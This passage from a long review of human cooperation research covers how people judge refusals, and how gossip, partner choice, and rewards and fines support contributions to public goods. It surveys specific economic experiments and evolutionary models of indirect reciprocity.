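Scorers may also be able to refuse sometimes without losing help. If donors help everyone whose score is above zero, Anna loses nothing when hers falls from 15 to 14. Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who considered their own score as well as the recipient's. When everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy was to help people with a score of at least zero, but only while one's own score was below one. When only some players saw each decision, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached four, presumably to make up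 for good deeds that some players had missed.

In linked games, a contributor gives up less by building such a reserve in the public goods game, so image scoring might support the carrot after all if contributors have points to spare. But the same leniency also protects a free rider who is generous in the helping game. If a refusal counts equally in both games, someone who always helps and contributes slightly more than half the time keeps a score well above zero.

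### Later experiments on justified refusals

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, put second-order information on the screen, so their players didn't have to remember it. They had 192 students at Penn State University play 14 rounds of the helping game, in which no two people met twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either 25 or 75 cents. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew the recipient's last decision as a donor, and some also knew the last decision of the person the recipient had helped or refused to help.

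Donors gave most when they had second-order information, whether giving was cheap or expensive. The table shows how often these donors helped.

| What the recipient had last done | Gift cost 25 cents | Gift cost 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |

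The paper's text swaps the 80 and the 66, but only the order shown here fits its own averages.

Donors were a little more lenient towards people with an excuse for refusing, but neither difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.15 and *P* = 0.41). Standing predicts that a justified refuser should get help as often as someone who gave, but when gifts were expensive, justified refusers got help about half as often as people who had given to a giver. Bolton and colleagues nevertheless conclude that donors give more because second-order information lets them justify a refusal. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, since the extra information raised giving to people who had last given from 60% to 80%, but giving to people who had last refused stayed at 35–39%.

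Donors also gave less to people who had helped a refuser. This suggests something like stern judging, but these differences were also not significant at the 5% level (*P* = 0.08 and *P* = 0.06).

Several other experiments that Tateishi and Imada review had mixed results. Aljaž Ule and colleagues let donors buy second-order information for a small fee. Of the players who helped selectively, some relied only on what the recipient had done, and about half as many also considered whom she had done it to. In an experiment by Violet Swakman and colleagues, players used second-order information mainly when the recipient had refused someone, and they were more willing to help her if the person she refused had a bad record. This is a sensible way to economise, because the information may excuse a refusal but is rarely needed to judge a gift.

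Yamamoto and colleagues ran three experiments in Japan, with 200 participants each, that asked people for their opinions rather than having them give money. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over her night shift. In another, a resident asks a neighbour for personal advice, and the third describes a helping game. The person asking has either a good or a bad reputation, and the person asked agrees or refuses. Participants rated the person asked on reliability, likeability and how sympathetic they felt, for a total between 3 and 15. The median ratings below follow from the paper's regression results.

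| What the person did | Night shift | Advice | Helping game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped someone bad | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused someone bad | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused someone good | 6 | 6 | 8 |

In all three experiments, the median rating for refusing someone bad was exactly the midpoint of the scale, and the ratings formed a single peak there. A mixture of scorers, who condemn such refusals, and people who approve of them could produce the same median, but the ratings would have two peaks. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement, though they concede that a middling answer might also mean "don't know".

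This finding departs little from the carrot mechanism, although Yamamoto and colleagues present it as a departure from theory, which they take to require that people see justified refusals as good. Panchanathan and Boyd assume only that refusing a free rider does a Shunner no harm. If Clara's opinion of Anna stays the same after Anna refuses, Anna keeps her good reputation and doesn't have to give the lift. The staying rule works in the same way, and Yamamoto and colleagues note that theorists have proposed that ignoring how people treat someone bad is an evolutionarily stable rule.

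A more recent study, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), found the same pattern with three levels of reputation. Helping always raised a person's reputation by one level. Refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing someone with a bad reputation left the refuser's own reputation unchanged.

Tateishi and Imada's own experiment is the largest of these, with 604 participants in Japan. They divided people into two groups by whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, then asked them to rate donors in 16 scenarios from 0 to 100. The recipient had given either every time or never in the last five rounds. In both their own group and the other, participants thought worse of donors who had refused a good recipient than of those who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada had expected people to care more about second-order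 information within their own group, but this was true only for donors who had helped.

People therefore seem to distinguish justified from unjustified refusals when asked about a described case, but much less when they have to pay for a gift and, in Milinski's experiment, remember who did what. The vignettes may show what people consider fair, while the games show how much they act on it. None of these experiments included a public pool, so it is unclear how readily people excuse someone who refused to give to a free rider from another game.

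In at least one historical case, people explicitly agreed to excuse such conduct. Bolton and colleagues cite the economist Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who relied on agents overseas. The traders agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded on his own account, other agents could cheat him without counting as cheats themselves, which is standing applied to fraud. The traders also wrote one another many letters about their agents, so they didn't depend on memory.

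### Judging people who let wrongdoers off

Stern judging also condemns people who treat a wrongdoer too kindly. Sarah Mathew, in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, looked for such judgements among the Turkana, about a million people, mostly herders, in northern Kenya. Turkana men raid neighbouring groups for cattle, and each raid carries a 1% risk of death. A man who hangs back still benefits from his companions' bravery, so taking part resembles contributing to a public good. The Turkana have no central authority to punish cowards. Instead, men of the same age group beat or fine them.

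Mathew described a fictitious warrior who sees another man behave as a coward, and varied how the warrior responded. She asked adults whether the warrior had acted wrongly and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him, among other things. Participants disapproved more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more of a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also tended to condemn anyone who punished without consulting others.

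The test that compares doing nothing with punishing has 488 degrees of freedom, although only about 70 people took part. Mathew seems to have counted each person's seven answers as separate observations, which overstates the precision. But the difference is so large (*t* = 24.9) that it would surely survive a stricter test.

The Turkana evidently judge a man by whether his response fitted what the other man had done, as well as by whether he was kind or harsh. An image score records only the second. But Mathew heard of no actual case in which anyone had directly punished a man for failing to punish. Because she studied beatings and fines, her results don't show how the Turkana would judge someone who only withheld help from a coward. Withholding help should be easier to excuse, because the harshest judgements fell on people who used violence without good reason.

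### Gossip and missing information

In most of the models, everyone knows everyone's record. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated a population in which only about ten randomly chosen onlookers learned of each decision. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. In larger groups each person sees a smaller share of the decisions, so defectors more often meet someone who doesn't know their record.

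In a simpler model, Nowak and Sigmund derived a condition for cooperation to be stable. If *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, then

*q* > *c*/*b*.

With a gift that costs 2.50 marks and is worth 4, a donor would have to know more than 62.5% of the people she meets by reputation. In the simulations, a donor gave up only a tenth of what the recipient gained, so 10% would have been enough. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found a similar condition for people who cheat when they might not be seen, with the probability of discovery in place of *q*.

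Gossip can raise *q* without requiring everyone to be present. Milinski draws on an experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in which gossip about how someone had treated others strongly influenced whether players trusted that person with money. Milinski concludes that gossip conveys a reputation fairly reliably if people hear it from several sources.

But judging by standing requires more information than image scoring. An image scorer needs to hear only that Anna refused someone a lift, while someone who judges by standing also needs to hear that it was Ben and that Ben doesn't shovel. If those details are lost as the story spreads, Anna looks selfish. She therefore has good reason to tell people why she refused, which players who can only choose yes or no can't do.

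Gossip can also spread errors. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta point out that if one witness misjudges a person and everyone relies on his account, the whole population misjudges her. When people judge privately, a mistake misleads only those who make it, but people may then disagree about the same person.

### When onlookers disagree

Suppose Clara knows that Ben doesn't shovel, while David thinks he does. Anna refuses Ben a lift. If Clara and David both judge by standing, Clara excuses Anna and David condemns her. David then refuses to help Anna, which makes Clara think worse of him, so their disagreement about Ben has led them to disagree about Anna and about David's own refusal.

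Stern judging suffers most from this. Under that rule, two onlookers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. Suppose that they begin by agreeing about everybody, and that each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. The probability that both see the same thing is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If *a* is the probability that they agree about the recipient, they agree about the donor with probability

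0.905 × *a* + 0.095 × (1 – *a*).

After ten such steps, in which the two observers judge each new donor by how she treated the last one, they agree only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. If they judged by the last decision alone, as simple image scorers do, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because they wouldn't need to agree about the recipient. Agreement under standing falls between these two figures. Everyone who sees a person help thinks well of her, whomever she helped, so each act of help settles some disagreements.

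This casts some doubt on the stricter rule that did best in Inaba and Takahashi's simulations, at least for people who keep their opinions to themselves. It also limits Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's support for the leading eight. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta let players judge privately but left out errors of judgement, because including them would have made the computation unmanageable. When some players started with different opinions, the disagreements faded in some cases, but in others persisted and allowed invaders to earn more than the residents.

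Other models are more encouraging. Tateishi and Imada cite theoretical work by Yuma Fujimoto and Ohtsuki in which indirect reciprocity maintains cooperation even though people judge one another only privately. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores, so that one misjudgement moves a reputation by a single step instead of reversing it. The three-level reputations in the 2025 study share some of this advantage and match how its participants judged. A graded reputation tolerates gaps, as an image score does, and can still excuse a refusal, as standing does.

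Linking the helping game to a public good may also reduce disagreement about who is a free rider. In the Hamburg experiment, all six players saw on a screen who had contributed, so they had little to disagree about. Neighbours who clear a road together can see who is missing. Disagreement is more likely where contributions are hard to observe, as when someone decides not to fly to protect the climate.

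### The cost of keeping track

Even if onlookers agree, someone has to monitor the players. The 2016 model by Sasaki and colleagues treats the reputation system as a common good. Every player who discriminates consults a shared list of good and bad players, but only some give up *k* of their payoff to maintain it. Those who don't contribute get the same help and make the same decisions, so they always earn *k* more and displace the contributors, however small *k* is.

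Their remedy, to refuse help to anyone who hasn't paid, works only if the help is worth more than the list costs. If nearly everyone pays and discriminates by standing or stern judging, a payer does better than a defector when

(*b* – *c*) × (1 – *e*)/(1 + *e*) > *k*.

In the paper's example, help costs the giver 1 and is worth 1.5 to the recipient, 1% of gifts fail, and the list costs each payer 0.3. The left side comes to 0.49, so the arrangement is stable. It took over in about 61% of the possible starting mixtures of the model's four strategies. In the rest, too few people paid at the start.

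The model suits an organisation that collects a fee from everyone better than it suits neighbours. Sasaki and colleagues compare the payment to an automatic utility bill, and assume in their main analysis that the system never makes a mistake about who has paid. They also leave out players who pay the fee but still help people who don't. These players are the counterparts of the contributing Reciprocators who can undermine Shunners. Preliminary results suggest that occasional errors in the payment stage would put them at a disadvantage.

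## Why people reward contributors

A reliable record lets donors recognise contributors, but donors still need a reason to reward them. Suppose Clara, who shovels the road every winter, needs a lift to the station, and Anna drives her. Anna may be protecting her reputation, because the neighbours will hear about the lift and may help her later. She may simply feel that Clara deserves a favour in return. Or she may want someone reliable to share the school run with, and Clara seems reliable because she shovels every winter.

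Clara gets her lift in each case, but the three motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Donor's motive | Nobody will learn what she did | The game is about to end | People can choose their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting her own name | Stops giving | Stops giving | Gives more, in order to be chosen |
| Repaying people who were good to others | Still favours contributors | Still favours contributors | Behaves as before |
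| Seeking a trustworthy partner | Still favours contributors who may deal with her later | Stops once no dealings remain | Picks contributors |

Seeking a partner makes sense only if the two people can deal with each other later, which the rules of the helping game prevent.

The motives also differ in how much they promote the common good, because help gives people a reason to contribute only if it is selective. A donor who cares only about her reputation has a reason to be selective if onlookers judge by standing, but not if they judge by image scoring.

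### Donors whose decisions nobody sees

In most helping games every donor also builds a record, so a donor might give to a generous recipient out of self-interest or from a wish to repay her. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) separated these motives by hiding half of the records.

The experiment consisted of five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. In each of 80 rounds, the computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points to give the other 15. A student's score was the number of times she had given in her last five decisions as a donor. Half the students had a public score, which donors could see, for the first 40 rounds and a private one for the last 40. The other half had the reverse. Everyone knew this beforehand, and the experimenters cleared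 all scores at the switch, so a donor with a private score had no reputation to gain by giving.

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | Helped 74% of the time | Helped 69% of the time |
| Donor's score private | Helped 37% of the time | Helped 32% of the time |

People helped roughly twice as often when they had a public score, so many of them clearly cared about their own reputations. But donors still helped about a third of the time when neither player's record was visible. Neither reputation nor repayment can explain those gifts, which probably came from kindness or a wish to increase total earnings.

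Donors with private scores gave more often to recipients with higher scores, which is the evidence for repayment. They never helped anyone with a score of 1. The relation was positive in all five sessions, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times. The small difference between 37% and 32% doesn't measure this selectivity, because the 37% averages over generous and stingy recipients.

Donors with public scores were also selective, but in Engelmann and Fischbacher's statistical model, each extra point on the recipient's score affected them about a third less than it affected donors without public scores. Concern for their own reputations therefore made people more generous but less discriminating. The extra help only partly serves the carrot mechanism, because some of it goes to people who haven't earned it.

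The unobserved donors couldn't tell whether they were returning a favour, because they saw only the recipient's score. With 16 players, there was about a 29% chance that at least one of the five decisions in that score had concerned the donor herself. Engelmann and Fischbacher prefer a model by the economist David Levine, in which people are kinder to those they believe to be kind. It also explains why recipients with private scores got nearly as much help as the others, since donors who know nothing about a person should treat her as average. A wish to help the poorest players doesn't explain the results, because players with low scores earned less and still got less help.

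Some donors may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who could see every decision. That would explain why they gave in private, but they would still have been rewarding generous people for no material gain.

Helping fell only in the last two rounds, mainly among donors with public scores. Nearly all of the decline came from players who had helped much more when others could see their record, as the table of motives predicts for people protecting their reputations. The other players kept helping. The experiment shows that people will reward generosity towards others at their own expense, but it had no public pool, so it doesn't show how strongly they would reward someone who had contributed to one.

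### What the different players earned

Engelmann and Fischbacher also classified their 80 players in two ways. They called a player strongly strategic if she helped at least twice as often when her score was public, and reciprocal if she clearly gave more to recipients with higher scores.

| | Reciprocal | Not reciprocal |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly strategic | 20 players | 23 players |
| Weakly strategic or not at all | 19 players | 18 players |

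Strongly strategic players who weren't reciprocal earned 1.23 times the average for their session, while reciprocal players who were at most weakly strategic earned 0.69 times the average. If people imitated whoever earned most, those who reward generosity for its own sake would soon disappear, and others would no longer have a reason to be generous. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that players who consider only their own score could invade in this way.

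But the experiment favoured the strategists, because for half of the session each player knew that giving would bring her nothing in return. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare a player with a private score to a visitor who stays in a small town long enough to hear the gossip but leaves before any gossip about her can spread. Residents can rarely be so sure that nobody will find out how they behave. They would have to help more often to keep a good reputation, so the strategist's advantage over a sincere helper would surely be smaller.

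Of the 20 players who never helped in private, eight were reciprocal in public. They gave only when it might benefit them, but they gave more to generous recipients. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that these players wanted to give others an incentive to help. Even calculating people may therefore provide some of the selective rewarding that the carrot mechanism depends on.

People could afford to reward contributors. A player was a donor half the time, so each point on her score reduced her income by 0.6 points per round. Adding this cost back to the profits reported in the paper gives her chance of receiving help.

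| Public score | Profit per round | Chance of receiving help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.39 | 43% |
| 4 | 2.42 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.92 | 66% |

Players who gave five times out of five received hardly more help than those who gave four times. A donor could therefore refuse one request in five with almost no harm to her reputation, and she gained overall by doing so. Players seem to have noticed this, since 4 was the most common public score and 0 the most common private one. This means that donors with high enough scores can refuse an occasional free rider even when onlookers don't excuse the refusal.

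### Trusting contributors with money

The helping game reveals little about the search for partners. *Reputational Benefits of Altruism and Altruistic Punishment* (Barclay, 2005) describes an experiment, first published in 2004, in which people played a public goods game and then a trust game instead of a helping game. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The sender profits if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

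At McMaster University in Canada, 120 people played in groups of four. In each of five rounds, they could pay up to 10 laboratory dollars into a pool, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group, so a contributor lost 60 cents on each dollar paid in. Ten groups knew only that another money game would follow. Ten knew that each player would then play a trust game with each of the other three and could send each of them up to $10. In the last ten groups, players knew that they would each choose one person and could send that person up to $30. A blackboard showed everyone's contributions throughout.

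Contributions were higher in the groups that knew about the trust game (*P* = 0.022). They rose slightly over the rounds in those groups and fell in the others. In the last round, contributions dropped by $3.20 per group where everyone would play the trust game with everyone, but rose by $1.28 where players had to be chosen to play it (*P* = 0.036). Barclay takes this as evidence of competitive altruism, in which people try to be more generous than one another to win partners. The effect is small given that each group could contribute up to $40 a round, and contributions in these two kinds of group didn't differ over the game as a whole.

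Players who knew about the trust game sent more money to larger contributors. The correlation between contributions and money received was 0.72 when players played the trust game with everyone and 0.53 when they chose one person to play with. A player who contributed everything in all five rounds gave up a net $30. Because the experimenter tripled the money sent in the trust game, an extra $10 in total from the other players would have made up for that loss if she returned none of it.

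Barclay argues that the senders were trusting contributors rather than rewarding them. The senders gave the top contributors about half the possible amount, whereas players in other experiments had given top contributors only a tenth or a fifth as a reward. The senders also gave something to the lowest contributors, whom people usually prefer to punish. Large contributors didn't send more than others, although one would expect generous people to do most of the rewarding.

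These arguments show that senders hoped to get money back, but not that this is why they preferred contributors. A sender could invest some money in everybody and a little extra in those who deserved it. She had also received 40 cents from every dollar others paid into the pool, so she might have been repaying a favour.

The trust doesn't seem to have been well founded either. Only the amount a player sent to others significantly predicted the share she was willing to return. Large contributors were not detectably more trustworthy, perhaps because some had contributed to attract money they meant to keep. Senders may have suspected this. When each player could trust only one person, the top contributor received no more than the second or third, and only the lowest received less. Barclay suggests that people discounted generosity most when faking it was most profitable.

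### Competing to be chosen

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, avoided the problem of repaid favours by having an outsider choose a partner. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, two adults each decided how much of $10 to donate, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person, who had taken no part, then played with one of the two. In some versions, the experimenters paired them at random instead of letting the third person choose.

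Barclay and Willer found that people gave more when a newcomer could choose between them than when she could only see what they had given. Newcomers chose the more generous person more often, although they had received nothing from either. People were also more sceptical of generosity when there was more to gain from faking it.

*Reputation-based partner choice is an effective alternative to indirect reciprocity* (Sylwester and Roberts, 2013) compared this kind of competition with the helping game. Twenty groups of four played the public goods game until contributions had declined. Some groups then alternated it with helping games, as in Hamburg, and the others with games in which players chose partners who could repay them directly. Contributions recovered in the groups that chose partners, and were higher than in the groups that played the helping game. Contributing was profitable in both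 cases, and there was some evidence that it was more profitable with partner choice.

This is the most direct comparison of the two mechanisms, but the groups differed in two ways. Players in one kind of group could choose their partners, and those partners could repay them. The higher contributions might therefore reflect the value of a partnership more than the freedom to choose. To separate these two effects, experimenters would have to assign partners for the same repeated game, or let donors in the helping game choose their recipients.

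Later work suggests that how much people gain from being chosen matters a good deal. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, studied people who could spend their own money as third parties to other people's dealings. They spent about as much when others could only observe them as when others could also choose them as partners. Batistoni and colleagues point out that anyone chosen in the two earlier experiments received new money to play with. In the 2022 study, the person chosen entered a trust game in which the partner might send nothing. Barclay's first experiment also used a trust game, and the need to be chosen made a difference only in the last round.

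Letting people choose their partners may also give them better information about each other. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021), players contributed more when others could select them, and contributors passed on more honest messages than free riders. Both effects would help a group that relies on gossip to identify free riders.

### Requests from strangers

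Van Apeldoorn and Schram's field experiment is also relevant to donors' motives. In it, fictional travellers asked members of a website for a free service. All 189 requests came from profiles that described the traveller as a good person, but only about half showed that the traveller had provided the service to others.

Members accepted 28% of requests from travellers with a history of service and 13% of requests from other travellers. A simple test gives a *P* of about 0.01. The difference appeared for Dutch women, Dutch men and Israeli men. Israeli women did slightly worse with a history of service, but that comparison is between only four acceptances and five. Members who had received more services were no more likely to agree, so upstream reciprocity doesn't explain their help.

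It is unclear why members favoured travellers who had already provided the service. Members can earn a public reference by providing it, which gives them a reason to accept requests but little reason to prefer one traveller over another. They may have wanted to repay someone who had served other people, or they may have been looking for a useful contact, since such a traveller might one day provide the service to them. According to the paper's abstract, the reason was not the traveller's trustworthiness as a user of the service, but the discussion leaves open the possibility that members trusted such travellers more.

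Redhead and colleagues found that Colombian villagers gave more to people their community considered generous, and were less likely to exploit or punish them. The villagers made their decisions in the games privately, so they were unlikely to be protecting their own reputations. Redhead and colleagues interpret the villagers' behaviour as partner choice. Neighbours who expect to deal with one another for years have reason to build relationships with generous people, but they might also think that such people deserve more.

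### Partner choice as a rival explanation

Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, argue that partner choice better explains much of what researchers have attributed to indirect reciprocity. People choosing a partner use past conduct to predict who will be a good one, and unlike donors in the helping game, they benefit from the relationship themselves. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) makes the same point, that the chooser needn't give up anything to compensate the helper, so there is no sacrifice to explain in providing the carrot.

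Roberts and colleagues add that indirect reciprocity, unlike partner choice, requires people to excuse justified refusals, and the evidence that they do is mixed. They also doubt that indirect reciprocity could sustain cooperation in large, mobile societies. People who will never meet again are unlikely to know one another's reputations, and people who do know one another's reputations can usually form lasting relationships. Partner choice also explains why people try to outdo one another, since someone who wants to be chosen has to be more generous than her rivals.

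Their argument that indirect reciprocity can't explain gifts to charity is weaker. They hold that the giver can't make her gift depend on whether the recipient has helped others, but in linked games only the reward has to depend on past conduct. Students in the UNICEF experiment did give more help to those who had donated.

The main problem with partner choice as an explanation is that the computer assigned recipients in the alternating games, so donors could not choose their partners. Roberts himself wrote in 2015 that all earlier treatments of indirect reciprocity assigned recipients this way, and Milinski lists partner choice as a separate mechanism.

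A Hamburg donor might still have hoped that a reward would keep a contributor paying into their shared pool. Each contribution was worth 83 pfennigs to the donor, so a gift of 2.50 marks would have had to lead to about three extra contributions to cover its cost. Donors who rewarded contributors to a different pool in 2005 couldn't hope to benefit from further contributions.

Defenders of partner choice can answer that people bring habits into the laboratory. Someone who has learned to build relationships with generous people may keep doing so with a stranger assigned by a computer. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with assigned partners, because the theory then predicts the same behaviour as a wish to repay.

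A better test is how people act once they know how someone treats them personally. A donor who wants to reward people for being kind to others should still care about their reputation, whereas someone looking for a partner should rely on her own experience. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (2012) reports two studies that tested this with a two-round trust game. The odds that people cooperated in the second round were 11 times as high in one study, and 8 times as high in the other, if their partner had cooperated with them in the first. Given that experience, a partner's reputation for treating others well didn't make people more cooperative, and in the second study they cooperated less with partners who had such a reputation. This suggests, as the paper argues, that people use reputation to find profitable partners and stop using it when they have better evidence.

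This is evidence against a strong wish to repay, at least between people who already have dealings with each other. But it doesn't explain the unobserved donors in Zurich, who favoured generous recipients without learning anything about how those recipients would treat them. Some people evidently reward generosity for its own sake, but the motive may be too weak to show when they have something more personal to respond to.

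Roberts and colleagues accept that researchers need more experiments that clearly separate the two mechanisms. An informative experiment on the carrot mechanism would hide donors' records, as in Zurich, and let donors decide whether to help people who had contributed to a pool from which the donors had received nothing. Experimenters could then compare donors who choose their recipients with donors who don't.

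Choosing partners by their reputation may also have a drawback. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) presents a model in which people who could choose new partners usually cooperated more when others could see them and less when nobody could. Someone who can easily replace a partner has less reason to protect her, and may leave when she most needs help. On Anna's road, neighbours who can choose their partners might all shovel when others can see them, but be less willing to look after one another when nobody would know.

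## Rewards paid directly to contributors

A group can also reward its contributors without a second game. On the snowy road, each household could give every shoveller a bottle of wine. Experimenters model this by adding a stage to each round of the public goods game, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to raise the others' earnings. The rewards come from people who have benefited from the contributions. If the group stays together, a player who receives a reward can later reward the giver, which the rules of the helping game prevent.

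### The cost of rewarding everyone

A reward costs the giver money, and the more people contribute, the more rewards are due. If all four members of a group reward every other member who contributes, a single contributor receives three rewards. Four contributors receive 12 between them and expect another 12 in the next round. Fining free riders is expensive when there are many of them, but costs nothing once everyone contributes. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, note that the threat of a fine can be enough to make people contribute, whereas people who contribute in the hope of a reward have to receive it.

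Rewards also raise the second-order free-rider problem, because each player would rather leave the cost of rewarding to the others. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Pal and Hilbe (2022) worked out the conditions under which players would keep rewarding one another anyway. These conditions are easy to apply to the four-player game with a doubled pool, where contributing €1 costs a player a net 50 cents.

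Suppose each of the other three players gives a contributor a reward worth 20 cents. She gets 60 cents, which makes contributing worthwhile. If one of them stops, she gets only 40 cents and has no reason to contribute, so each rewarder would lose her contribution by stopping. But if a reward is worth 30 cents, two rewarders are enough, and the third can save money by stopping without losing anyone's contribution. A group in which everybody rewards everybody is therefore stable only if each reward is worth between about 17 and 25 cents. With larger rewards, only some players give them, and the rest rely on those who do.

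Players also need to know who gives rewards. If each reward costs the giver 10 cents, rewarding three people costs her 30 cents a round. If she stops, she risks losing three contributions, each worth 50 cents to her. Continuing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 20% chance that the others know her policy when they decide whether to contribute.

### Why rewarding needs a reputation

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, had studied this need for a reputation in a two-player game. In their example, each player can pay 1 to give the other 3. The recipient can then reward the sender by paying 1 to give them 2. With the reward, the sender ends up 1 ahead and the recipient keeps 2. Without it, the sender is 1 behind and the recipient keeps 3.

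If nobody can tell in advance who gives rewards, recipients who don't reward gifts earn more than those who do, so rewards disappear, and then gifts do too. Some players may still be willing to reward a gift, because this willingness doesn't reduce their earnings when no gifts arrive.

Reputation restarts the process. If people who normally refuse will sometimes give to a known rewarder, rewarders earn more than others and become common, and giving becomes worthwhile. But once gifts are common, a player who stops rewarding saves 1 each time and loses a gift worth 3 only if the other player knows and refuses her. She gains by stopping unless the chance of that is above one third. Sigmund and colleagues assumed that it was small, so in their model rewards disappeared again, then gifts, and the cycle repeated. Above one third, rewarding is stable, and Pal and Hilbe found this threshold too.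 In general, for rewarding to be stable, the chance that others know a player's policy must exceed the cost of a reward divided by the value of the gift.

With fines, even a tiny chance that a player's reputation is known can keep cooperation stable. When everyone gives, a player who is ready to fine refusers has nobody to fine, so she loses nothing by keeping that reputation. If she were known to let refusers off, she might receive fewer gifts and would save nothing. Sigmund and colleagues concluded that fines promote cooperation much better than rewards do. However, a population in which nobody gives and nobody fines is also stable in their model, so fines can preserve cooperation more easily than they can start it.

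### Rewards first, fines later

Hilbe and Sigmund (2010), in *Incentives and Opportunism*, therefore gave players both options. In their main example, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 4. The recipient can then pay 2 to raise or lower the donor's income by 2. With probability *μ*, the donor knows the recipient's policy beforehand and helps only if the recipient uses rewards or fines. When he doesn't know the policy, he follows a default of either helping or refusing. The table shows what a recipient earns on average.

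| Recipient's policy | Donors refuse by default | Donors help by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reward help | 2*μ* | 2 |
| Fine refusals | 6*μ* – 2 | 4 |
| Do neither | 0 | 4 – 4*μ* |

Suppose donors know the policies of 30% of recipients and refuse to help the rest. Recipients who reward help then earn 0.6, those who do nothing earn 0, and those who fine refusals lose 0.2, because they lose more by imposing many fines than they gain from occasional help. Rewarders therefore spread. Once most recipients are rewarders, donors gain by helping even when they don't know a recipient's policy, so helping becomes the default. Recipients who fine now earn 4, since there is nobody to fine, while rewarders earn 2. Players who fine therefore replace those who reward, and cooperation lasts. Cooperation wouldn't last without fines, because recipients who do nothing now earn 2.8, which is also more than rewarders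 earn.

Rewards make cooperation possible with less information. With fines alone, cooperation took over once donors knew roughly a third of the policies; with rewards as well, a quarter was enough. The difference was largest in a population of 100 refusers who knew nothing about one another. The population took almost 500,000 mutations to leave that state with fines alone, but about 500 with both fines and rewards.

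An institution can follow the same sequence deliberately. In *How ‘First Carrot, Then Stick’ Incentives Promote Cooperation*, Sasaki, Chen and colleagues modelled an institution with a limited budget that rewards cooperators while they are rare and switches to fining defectors once cooperators are common enough. This policy achieved full cooperation at a comparatively low cost.

In Hilbe and Sigmund's model, rewards disappear even when they would make everyone richer. If a reward costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, people who reward one another earn 2 more per encounter than people who rely on fines. But a player who switches from rewarding to fining still collects rewards for helping and no longer pays any. She gains by switching because nobody in the model can respond to a missing reward. Hilbe and Sigmund accept that real players who meet again would feel cheated and stop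 rewarding her. Those players would be treating rewards as a trade as well as an incentive to contribute, which mattered a great deal in experiments.

### Do rewards last in experiments?

Sefton and his co-authors had 36 groups of students in Indiana play ten rounds of a four-player game in which contributions to a shared pool were doubled. For ten more rounds, players in nine groups could also reward one another, players in another nine could fine one another, players in another nine could do both, and the last nine groups carried on as before. Each player had six extra 10-cent tokens a round for this. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 10 cents, so rewards only transferred money between players. The screen listed contributions in a new random order every round, so players couldn't recognise anyone from earlier rounds.

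Players who could only reward gave away 41% of these tokens at first and 3% by the end. They contributed more than the groups without rewards for most of the ten rounds, but their contributions dropped sharply from the seventh round and ended lower than theirs. With fines, contributions stayed above half the maximum. But neither rewards (*P* = 0.089) nor fines (*P* = 0.191) raised average contributions over the ten rounds significantly at the 5% level. The groups with fines earned the smallest share of what they could have earned.

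Players gave fewer rewards over time, even though rewards seem to have encouraged recipients to contribute. A one-token reward was associated with roughly one extra token contributed in the next round. That extra token made the group 10 cents richer, but the player who had paid 10 cents for the reward got only 5 cents back. If someone else paid for the next reward, she would receive the same 5 cents.

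*Carrots without Bite* (Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova, 2011) summarises the early experiments, including a 2010 study by Sutter, Haigner and Kocher. According to this summary, rewards increase cooperation only if they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver, and even then they increase it less than fines do.

*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) tested rewards under conditions that favoured them much more. At Harvard, 192 people played in groups of four for 50 rounds, with the same partners throughout and without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round, everyone could contribute up to 20 units to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. In some groups, each player could then decide separately whether to reward each of the other three, paying 4 units to give that person 12. Other groups had fines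 with the same ratio of cost to effect, both rewards and fines, or neither.

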